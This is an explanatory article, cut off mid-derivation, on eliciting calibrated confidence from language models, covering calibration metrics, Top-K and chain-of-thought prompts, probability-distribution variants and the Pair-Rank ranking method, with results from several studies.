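# Top-K ranking and chain-of-thought prompting for eliciting calibrated confidence from language models

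## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to be calibrated?

Confidence elicitation means getting a language model to estimate how likely its answer to a question is to be right. The model can write this estimate as text, just as it writes the answer. For example, a user who asks for the capital of Australia and a degree of confidence may get back "Canberra, 95%". If these percentages were reliable, a user could accept answers above some threshold and check the rest by hand. In practice they are usually too high, and since 2023 researchers have tried to improve them by changing the prompt, the text that the model receives.

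Confidence scores can be too high or too low on average, and they can fail to differ between right and wrong answers. A prompt may correct the average without making wrong answers any easier to identify, so a claim that a prompt "improves confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two improved.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The oldest source of a model's confidence is token probability. Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" serve directly as confidence in the four options. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris",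 so the probability of any one wording understates the probability of the answer. A sentence can also be false even when every word follows naturally from the last. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*.

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can read its token probabilities, but a company that serves a model over the internet can withhold them, and many did in 2023. When Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, they still could not get usable token probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3, and they made their comparison on GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1.

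Agreement among samples needs no such access. The user puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often an answer recurs. If $m$ out of $M$ sampled answers agree with a given answer, the confidence in that answer is

$$C = \frac{m}{M}.$$

This measure, often called self-consistency, works with any model that can be queried repeatedly, but it takes $M$ times the compute of a single query. It also requires a rule for when two wordings count as the same answer, and researchers often use a second language model to decide. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples per question, while Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) drew ten in *Just Ask for Calibration*.

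Verbalized confidence is the likelihood that a model states in its output, as a number or a phrase. Getting it takes one query and works with any model that can follow the instruction. A typical plain prompt, from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), asks for the letter of the chosen option and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. The number has an advantage over token probability because it refers to the meaning of the answer rather than one wording of it. But nothing in the procedure forces the number to follow from the model's internal probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt.

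### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

Let $c_i$ be the confidence attached to the answer to question $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores are calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is always relative to some set of questions, and a model can be calibrated on trivia but not on law.

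The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i).$$

A positive gap means overconfidence. Excess confidence on hard questions can cancel a shortage of it on easy ones, so a gap of zero proves little. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the absolute gap within each bin:

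$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with mean confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and accuracy $\bar{y}_b$. The result depends on the bins, and practice varies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width; Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1; Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins. Tian and colleagues define the error within each bin as a squared one. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore deserve little weight.

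Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

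A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores matters, so lowering every score by 20 points leaves AUROC exactly where it was. (Tian and colleagues report a figure called AUC that is something else, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. It rises with accuracy as well as with discrimination.)

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties:

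$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, whose derivative $2(p-q)$ vanishes only at $p = q$. With one bin for each distinct stated value and overall accuracy $a$, the score splits exactly into three parts:

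$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{c}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2 \;+\; a(1-a) \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{y}_b - a)^2.$$

The first sum penalizes miscalibration. The term $a(1-a)$ depends only on accuracy and equals the score a model would get by always stating its own accuracy. The subtracted sum rewards the model for sorting questions into groups that differ in how often it gets them right.

Temperature scaling is a correction that someone applies after the model has answered. Given probabilities $p_k$ for the possible classes, it replaces them with

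$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{p_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}},$$

and picks the single number $\beta$ that best fits a set of questions with known answers (by minimising the negative log-likelihood). A $\beta$ below 1 flattens the probabilities and reduces confidence. If the two classes are simply "right" and "wrong", any positive $\beta$ preserves the order of the scores, and AUROC does not move. The method remains in wide use, according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), and it sets a standard for any prompt whose only effect is to lower the average.

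### Ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table gives the metrics for four possible sets of confidence scores on those ten answers.

| Confidence stated | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 60% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
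| 95% on five (four right), 85% on five (two right) | 90% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

If the model states 90% for all ten answers, they fall in one bin, and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The six right answers each have a squared error of 0.01 and the four wrong ones 0.81, so the Brier score, which is the mean, is 0.33. Temperature scaling with $\beta$ of about 0.18 turns every 90% into 60%. This lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, but the user still can't tell which four answers are wrong.

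The mixture of 80% and 40% has the same perfect ECE, but now the numbers are informative. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The mixture of 95% and 85% puts the same answers in the same order and has the same AUROC, with an ECE as bad as that of the model that always states 90%. (One-parameter scaling could help it only in part, since no positive $\beta$ takes an 85% below 50%.)

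A low ECE alone does not show that a model's confidence scores separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random between two options, always states 50% confidence, and so has a perfect ECE. The scores can also be useful when ECE is high.

### Why researchers began asking for a number

Token probabilities looked promising at first. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied base models, which have only been pre-trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt showed lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

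The models that the public uses have had further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. After such training, the token probabilities of the Anthropic models looked miscalibrated, though a single temperature adjustment restored fairly good calibration on several tests. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF also generally made the token probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model less calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that calibration worsens even where the added training raises accuracy.

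Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for both halves of this history. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A model that is 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60% of them could reduce its loss by shifting a little probability away from its most probable answers, and pre-training should find such an easy improvement. The argument requires that the model can in effect anticipate how its own answers will be distributed, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove some of its steps but only conjecture others. Preference training minimises a different quantity. It rewards the preferred answer, which pushes probability towards that answer, with no penalty when the probability exceeds the rate at which the answer is right.

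Their evidence comes from agreement among samples rather than token probabilities, across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but many models with later training were not, and these were usually overconfident. A comparison of three models descended from Mistral-7B isolates the cause fairly well. The base model and a version trained to imitate good responses (still with cross-entropy) were better calibrated, while a version that had also been trained on human preferences, using direct preference optimisation, was significantly miscalibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that this effect has been called "preference collapse", in which a model trained towards the preferred response neglects alternatives that may be correct. *Mapping from Meaning*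 (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive than its base version to the rewording of a question.

Temperature adjustment requires a model's probabilities, which the leading commercial models mostly did not provide in 2023. Tian and colleagues therefore asked models to state their confidence and compared this with agreement among ten sampled answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, plain stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement, with an ECE of 0.068 against 0.140 for GPT-3.5 and 0.024 against 0.078 for GPT-4. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, its advantage shrank for GPT-3.5 (0.234 against 0.256), and it did worse than agreement for Anthropic's Claude 1 (0.265 against 0.216). These gains were in calibration, while on the accuracy-coverage measure the two methods were almost level for GPT-3.5, at 0.879 and 0.869 on TriviaQA and 0.744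 and 0.752 on SciQ.

Trivia proved to be an easy test of calibration. Xiong and colleagues used a plain prompt to ask five models for an answer and a confidence level on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic tasks, law and ethics. The stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of 5, whether or not the answer was right.

| Model (Xiong and colleagues) | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
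|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Calibration error (ECE) and AUROC both improve with the stronger models, but ECE improves more. GPT-4's ECE is about a third of GPT-3's, while its AUROC is still closer to chance than to perfect separation. Part of the fall in ECE follows almost automatically from higher accuracy, because a model that always states a confidence near 90% becomes better calibrated just by getting more questions right. The two measures can also diverge within one model. GPT-4's worst ECE (0.31) and best AUROC (0.81) both came on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where its confidence was far too high but still fairly informative.

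### Models of 2025 and 2026

Plain verbalized confidence has improved since then in the best models but remains poor in others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models, all released in 2025 or 2026, on 200 private four-option questions, running each model three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, with ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086 respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, with an ECE of 0.344 and a Brier score of 0.367, and it stated either about 25% confidence or 80% to 100%. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

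Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of the questions right, so stating 76% confidence on every question would have given it a Brier score of about 0.18. Its actual score was 0.103, so its confidence did vary with whether it was right. Some of that improvement was easy to get, however. A quarter of the questions were unknowable by design (the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, say), and a model can give these low confidence and arithmetic questions high confidence without any insight into its own mistakes. The test is also small, and its human baseline, a Brier score of 0.105, comes from one volunteer.

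Much smaller models have hardly changed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

The preregistered study by Michael and colleagues is the broadest recent one, covering eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points on average. Most of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the multiple-choice ones asked for a probability on every option, so the study does not quite test plain requests. The models also showed the hard-easy effect, a pattern familiar from research on people. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on science trivia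 and reading comprehension, with the smallest Llama model as the one exception.

Sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. United States life tables give the actual probability. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the actual figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of being within 20 years, when the actual figure was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by too little. Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, so that if it responds only weakly to difficulty, it must be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.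 The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends as much on the choice of questions as on the model.

LifeEval also compared five reasoning models, trained to reason at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models were better calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and a correlation between stated and actual probability of 0.94 compared with 0.48. The chat models also favored round numbers more, giving a multiple of 5 as their confidence in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. These differences may not be due to reasoning alone, because the models also vary in size and other ways. Life expectancy is also an unusual subject, with published tables that the models may have seen in training.

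Overconfidence is still clear on problems at the edge of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open geometry conjectures that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach, gave a probability of success for each, and then attempted them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the mean forecast was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%, for an ECE of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, almost the same as in the ten-question example where the ECE was zero. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A forecast made before any attempt differs from confidence in a finished answer, and nine successes are few. Still, a mathematician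 could have used the forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first, but would have been badly misled by treating them as probabilities.

Top-K and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts are meant to elicit better-calibrated confidence than a plain request. A Top-K prompt asks the model for its K best answers and the probability that each is correct. A CoT prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before giving an answer and a confidence.

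## What happens when a model must give several answers with a probability for each?

The Top-K prompt comes from the 2023 study in which Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among samples. It tells the model to give each guess a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, keep each guess short and add no explanation. If a user asks for the capital of Australia with K set to 4, the model might write "Canberra, 0.80; Sydney, 0.15; Melbourne, 0.04; Perth, 0.01". The guess with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, its probability becomes the confidence in that answer, and the other three guesses are discarded.

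The guess with the highest probability becomes the answer, wherever it appears in the list. If the model lists Sydney first with 0.40 and Canberra second with 0.50, the answer is Canberra. The prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1, so a model can give 0.80 to one answer and 0.30 to another even when only one of them can be right.

In the one-stage form of the prompt, the model writes guesses and probabilities together, in the order first guess, first probability, second guess, and so on. It therefore commits to a probability for its first guess before it has written the second. The two-stage form asks for the guesses in one turn and for all the probabilities in the next, so that the model has the whole list in front of it when it assigns the numbers. (The printed template for the first turn still contains a line for the first probability, apparently a leftover from the one-stage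 version.)

### The results of 2023

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They drew 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and used all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The models answered in their own words, so a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. GPT-4 graded TriviaQA, because GPT-3.5 had disagreed too often with a human grader there, and GPT-3.5 graded the other two sets. GPT-3.5 therefore graded its own answers on SciQ and TruthfulQA, although each dataset had the same grader for every prompt.

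The table gives the ECE for the one-stage prompt with one, two and four guesses, before any correction.

| Model | TriviaQA (1 / 2 / 4) | SciQ (1 / 2 / 4) | TruthfulQA (1 / 2 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 / 0.050 / 0.054 | 0.234 / 0.132 / 0.065 | 0.389 / 0.361 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 / 0.025 / 0.041 | 0.201 / 0.140 / 0.056 | 0.350 / 0.315 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 / 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.265 / 0.207 / 0.151 | 0.440 / 0.450 / 0.372 |
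| Claude 2 | 0.072 / 0.049 / 0.072 | 0.204 / 0.134 / 0.048 | 0.345 / 0.359 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071 / 0.060 / 0.069 | 0.196 / 0.153 / 0.105 | 0.386 / 0.340 / 0.231 |

On SciQ and TruthfulQA, every model had its lowest ECE with four guesses. On TriviaQA, four guesses gave a higher ECE than two for all five models, and a higher ECE than a single guess for GPT-4 and Claude 1. Calibration on TriviaQA was already fairly good, so there was little overconfidence to remove. Extra guesses seem to lower confidence whether or not it was too high, which would help on hard questions but can make models underconfident on easy ones.

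With four guesses, GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065, but the size of such improvements depends on whether Tian and colleagues squared the error within each bin, as in their definition of ECE. If they did, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 48 percentage points to 25, or by about half. If they did not, it fell from 23 points to 6.5, or by nearly three quarters. Ranking the prompts within the table is fair because they all share one definition, but the values may not be comparable with the ECEs that Xiong and colleagues reported for some of the same models.

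Discrimination hardly changed, judging by the accuracy-coverage measure. When GPT-3.5 gave four guesses instead of one, its score rose from 0.744 to 0.763 on SciQ and from 0.879 to 0.896 on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA. The other four models' scores also fell on TruthfulQA, by between 0.003 (GPT-4) and 0.100 (Claude 2), and Claude 2's score fell by 0.065 on SciQ.

The drop on TruthfulQA could mean that confidence ranked the answers less well or that more answers were wrong, because the measure also depends on accuracy, which the paper does not report. Either way, the extra guesses did not help a user find the right answers. They mainly improved the average level of confidence, and temperature scaling removed most of the difference between the prompts on SciQ.

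Only GPT-3.5 received the two-stage prompt. With one guess, its ECE was 0.131, 0.340 and 0.431 on the three sets, higher each time than with the one-stage prompt. As with the one-stage prompt, asking for four guesses lowered ECE, here to 0.050, 0.130 and 0.270. The one-stage prompt still did better on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and the two were almost level on TriviaQA, so having the full list of guesses before assigning any probability brought no clear advantage.

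### Newer models

Recent studies mostly include Top-K as a baseline for a newer method, usually with K set to 2. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) does this, as do the two studies with the fullest results. Since the largest gains in 2023 came with four guesses, two guesses may be a weak test of the idea. In the two fuller studies, the model also reasons step by step before listing its guesses, which the original prompt forbade. Both studies compare one guess with two, with reasoning first in each case.

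Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ran this comparison on three multiple-choice datasets, two of them medical, and two open-question datasets, one on general knowledge and one on clinical diagnosis. The table shows results for four of the models they tested, averaged over the datasets of each type.

| Model and question type | ECE, one → two guesses | AUROC, one → two guesses | Accuracy, one → two guesses |
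|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 → 0.178 | 0.648 → 0.734 | 72.0% → 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 → 0.186 | 0.679 → 0.705 | 67.2% → 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 → 0.195 | 0.689 → 0.707 | 66.3% → 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.285 → 0.242 | 0.712 → 0.671 | 58.3% → 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 0.313 → 0.302 | 0.656 → 0.645 | 63.9% → 63.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, open | 0.519 → 0.477 | 0.626 → 0.634 | 43.5% → 44.4% |
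| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 → 0.393 | 0.658 → 0.655 | 53.5% → 54.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 → 0.570 | 0.645 → 0.640 | 30.3% → 31.0% |

ECE fell in all eight rows, while AUROC rose in four and fell in four. GPT-4.1 was an exception, because its AUROC on multiple-choice questions rose by almost 0.09. For the two Qwen models, a second guess reduced ECE only slightly and barely changed AUROC.

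When the models had to supply a second answer, the accuracy of the chosen answer rose by up to one point for the smaller Qwen model and fell by 0.7 to 2.5 points for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. These losses are small, but on open questions they were large enough to matter to someone who cares more about the answer than about the confidence attached to it.

Much of the overconfidence remained. On MedXpertQA, the harder of the two medical multiple-choice sets, GPT-4.1 was right about 40% of the time, and asking for a second guess lowered its ECE from 0.564 to 0.402. Qwen3-4B was right about 17% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.768. On the easier medical set, DeepSeek-V3 answered 88% of the questions correctly. Its ECE was only 0.029 with one guess and rose to 0.044 with two, which resembles the 2023 result on TriviaQA.

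Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, also tested four models on 500 questions from each of three open-question sets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (questions asked in conversation). Asking for two guesses instead of one lowered the average ECE from 0.235 to 0.210 and raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.75, while accuracy fell from 69.7% to 69.2%. ECE improved in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and AUROC in eleven. This is a better result for discrimination than in the other rerun, although most of the AUROC gains were small and the largest were on CoQA.

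Both exceptions on ECE involved GPT-5-mini. On CoQA its ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.024, which hardly matters. On HotpotQA it rose from 0.118 to 0.197, and easy questions can't explain that increase because the model was right only about 62% of the time. Wang, Ma and Liu also found that the model's ECE rose on HotpotQA, from 0.084 to 0.137.

Asking for a second guess also improved results much less than repeated sampling did. When Wang and Zhang drew five responses per question and averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, the average ECE fell to 0.121 with one guess per response and 0.119 with two, and the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.82. A second guess therefore adds little when five responses are already being sampled.

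Wang, Ma and Liu tested whether asking for more guesses makes a bigger difference, using Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. ECE was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 when the model had to rate every option. AUROC was highest with two guesses (0.772, against 0.743 with four and 0.749 with all options), and accuracy fell from 71.6% with two guesses to 69.5% with all options. These results, from one small model on one test, do not repeat the steady improvement from two guesses to four that all five models of 2023 showed on SciQ. The extra guesses may have helped less because the model had already reasoned through the question before listing any answers.

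### Making the probabilities add up to one

Wang, Ma and Liu ran Top-K mainly to compare it with their own variant, the verbalized probability distribution. The variant's prompt asks for all plausible answers and requires their probabilities to sum to 1. On open questions, where nobody can list every possible answer, the model must include "None of the above" and assign it the remaining probability. The answer with the highest probability again counts as the model's answer.

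This variant had a lower ECE than Top-2 in every row of the table above. For GPT-4.1 on open questions, ECE was 0.100 instead of 0.186, and for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions it was 0.202 instead of 0.393. AUROC was higher in every row too, though usually by less than 0.05. Wang and Zhang used the same prompts and found an average ECE of 0.141 for this variant and 0.210 for Top-2, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.75.

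Wang, Ma and Liu removed one instruction at a time to test which part of the prompt improved calibration. Without the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, the prompt is a Top-K prompt in which K covers all the answers. Its ECE on multiple-choice questions was 0.391 for Qwen3-4B, almost the same as with two guesses, and 0.223 for GPT-4.1, worse than with two guesses. A longer list by itself therefore did not improve calibration. Removing the "None of the above" option also hurt calibration, especially for Qwen3-4B, whose ECE on open questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501.

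A user could also impose the constraint afterwards by dividing each stated probability by the total:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

If a model gives 80% to one answer and 30% to another, dividing each by their total gives 73% and 27%. On multiple-choice questions, this produced an even lower ECE than asking the model to make the numbers add up to 100% (0.109 against 0.136 for GPT-4.1). On open questions, it reduced GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674. Division corrects the average level of confidence about as well as the instruction does, but it can worsen the ordering of the answers by confidence.

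The distribution variant can overcorrect when a model is nearly always right. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions in the easier medical set correctly, and its ECE was 0.073 with the distribution, compared with 0.041 with Top-2 and 0.053 with a single confidence.

### Questions that do not suit a list of rivals

Top-K assumes that a question has several plausible answers and that only one of them is right. Competition mathematics often violates the first assumption, since a derivation usually ends in a single result. Wang, Ma and Liu tested Qwen3-4B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science problems. Asking for two guesses reduced accuracy from 73.4% to 68.4% and raised ECE from 0.239 to 0.281. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply a mean confidence of about 97% with either prompt. In that case, asking for a second guess left confidence almost unchanged,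 and calibration got worse because the model made more mistakes. AUROC nevertheless rose from 0.741 to 0.774.

Other questions have more than one right answer. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a set of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who won a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge required. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

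| Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence, single guess | Confidence, Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 94.8% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 94.7% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 93.1% | 62.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 92.3% | 56.9% |

Questions with more correct answers are easier, and the model answered them more accurately. But its Top-K confidence fell by 25 points as the number of correct answers grew, as if it were splitting probability among them. When the model gave a single guess, its confidence stayed above 92% regardless of how many correct answers there were.

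Top-K's confidence exceeds accuracy by just 2 points on questions with four correct answers, but this small gap doesn't show that Top-K works best on them, because the lines for confidence and accuracy just happen to cross near that point. In a mixture of all four kinds of question, Top-K states the highest confidence on the group where the model is least accurate and the lowest on the group where it is most accurate, which works against discrimination. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 would be wrong for questions with several correct answers, since six correct answers can each deserve a probability close to 1.

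### Several estimates of one probability

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for five estimates of the probability of a single statement, each with a weight, instead of several answers, and took the weighted average. Unlike the other studies here, it measures whether a more moderate probability still responds to evidence.

Each item describes a scene, makes a statement that may be true of it, and then adds a sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion. The model states a probability without the added sentence and with it, in separate queries. Jhang counted how often the probabilities were extreme (5% or less, or 95% or more) and measured how far the added sentence moved them in the direction that human annotators had marked. The main tests covered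 15 configurations of model and software, and the table shows four.

| Model | Extreme values, one → five estimates | Movement in the marked direction, one → five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% → 4.9% | 20.0 → 6.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% → 4.3% | 18.6 → 10.7 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% → 14.4% | 25.3 → 22.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% → 17.5% | 22.0 → 22.5 points |

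Extreme probabilities became rarer in all 15 configurations. In all but one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the probabilities also moved less in response to the evidence. The drop in responsiveness was severe for some small models and slight for most of the stronger ones. Qwen3-8B's probability also moved in the wrong direction more often, falling after 34% of strengthening sentences, up from 14%.

These results don't show whether calibration got better or worse. For each item, we know which direction the probability should move but not the correct probability, so we can't tell whether a movement of 25 points is too large or one of 6 points too small. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the disappearance of 95% and 100% from a model's output as an improvement in itself. When OLMo-2 gave five estimates, its numbers were far more moderate but reflected much less of the evidence.

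Part of the loss comes from averaging, which the ordinary Top-K prompt avoids by keeping only the highest-probability guess. When Jhang recalculated the results for Qwen3-8B using only the estimate with the largest weight, the loss of movement fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Using an unweighted average raised it to 10.3. The same ordering held in 14 of the 15 configurations, though Jhang devised this analysis after seeing the main results. The exception was OLMo-2, whose top-weighted estimate lost 14.5 points, slightly more than its weighted average. In most of OLMo-2's responses, the weights did not add up to roughly 1.

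## Can the order of the answers be turned into a probability?

A Top-K list ranks answers as well as giving their percentages. If a model writes "Canberra, 80%; Sydney, 15%", a user can ignore the percentages and keep only the order. Xiong and colleagues based a method called Pair-Rank on the premise that a model's ranking of two answers may be more reliable than the percentages it attaches to them. This is plausible because stated percentages are coarse. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions across 12 datasets. A single ranking doesn't provide a probability, so Pair-Rank derives one from how the order varies when the model answers the same question several times.

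### From several responses to one number

The procedure has three stages. The user chooses a prompt, such as Top-K or chain-of-thought (CoT), collects $M$ responses to it, and then combines them into one confidence score. Xiong and colleagues usually collected five responses at a sampling temperature of 0.7. (Sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and is separate from the temperature scaling that someone applies to finished scores.)

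Self-consistency uses only the share of responses that give an answer, so with five responses it can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Avg-Conf gives finer values by weighting each response by its stated confidence. Let $\hat{Y}_i$ be the top answer in response $i$ and $c_i$ the confidence stated for it, and let $\mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_i = a]$ be 1 if that answer is $a$ and 0 if not. The score for $a$ is then

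$$C_{\text{Avg}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_i = a]}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}.$$

If four responses give A at 90% and one gives B at 60%, self-consistency for A is 0.8 and Avg-Conf is 3.6/4.2, or about 0.86. The stated percentages affect Avg-Conf only when the responses disagree. If all five give A, Avg-Conf is 1 whether the model stated 95% or 55% each time, because the percentages cancel.

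Pair-Rank uses the whole list from each response but does not use the percentages. It assumes that the model has a probability distribution $P$ over the possible answers and that the model writes each list by drawing answers from $P$ without replacement. The first answer is $a$ with probability $P(a)$, the next is $b$ with probability $P(b)/(1-P(a))$, and so on. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model. Pair-Rank then looks for the $P$ that best explains the orders in the lists.

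### Deriving the formula

Under this assumption, the probability that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ is

$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}.$$

A short proof replaces the draws with a race. Give each answer $a$ its own alarm clock, which rings after a random time $T_a$. The times are independent and exponentially distributed with rate $P(a)$, so the probability that the clock is still silent at time $t$ is $e^{-P(a)t}$. The probability that the clock of $a$ rings before all the others is

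$$\int_0^\infty P(a)e^{-P(a)t}\prod_{b\neq a}e^{-P(b)t}\,dt = \frac{P(a)}{\sum_b P(b)} = P(a),$$

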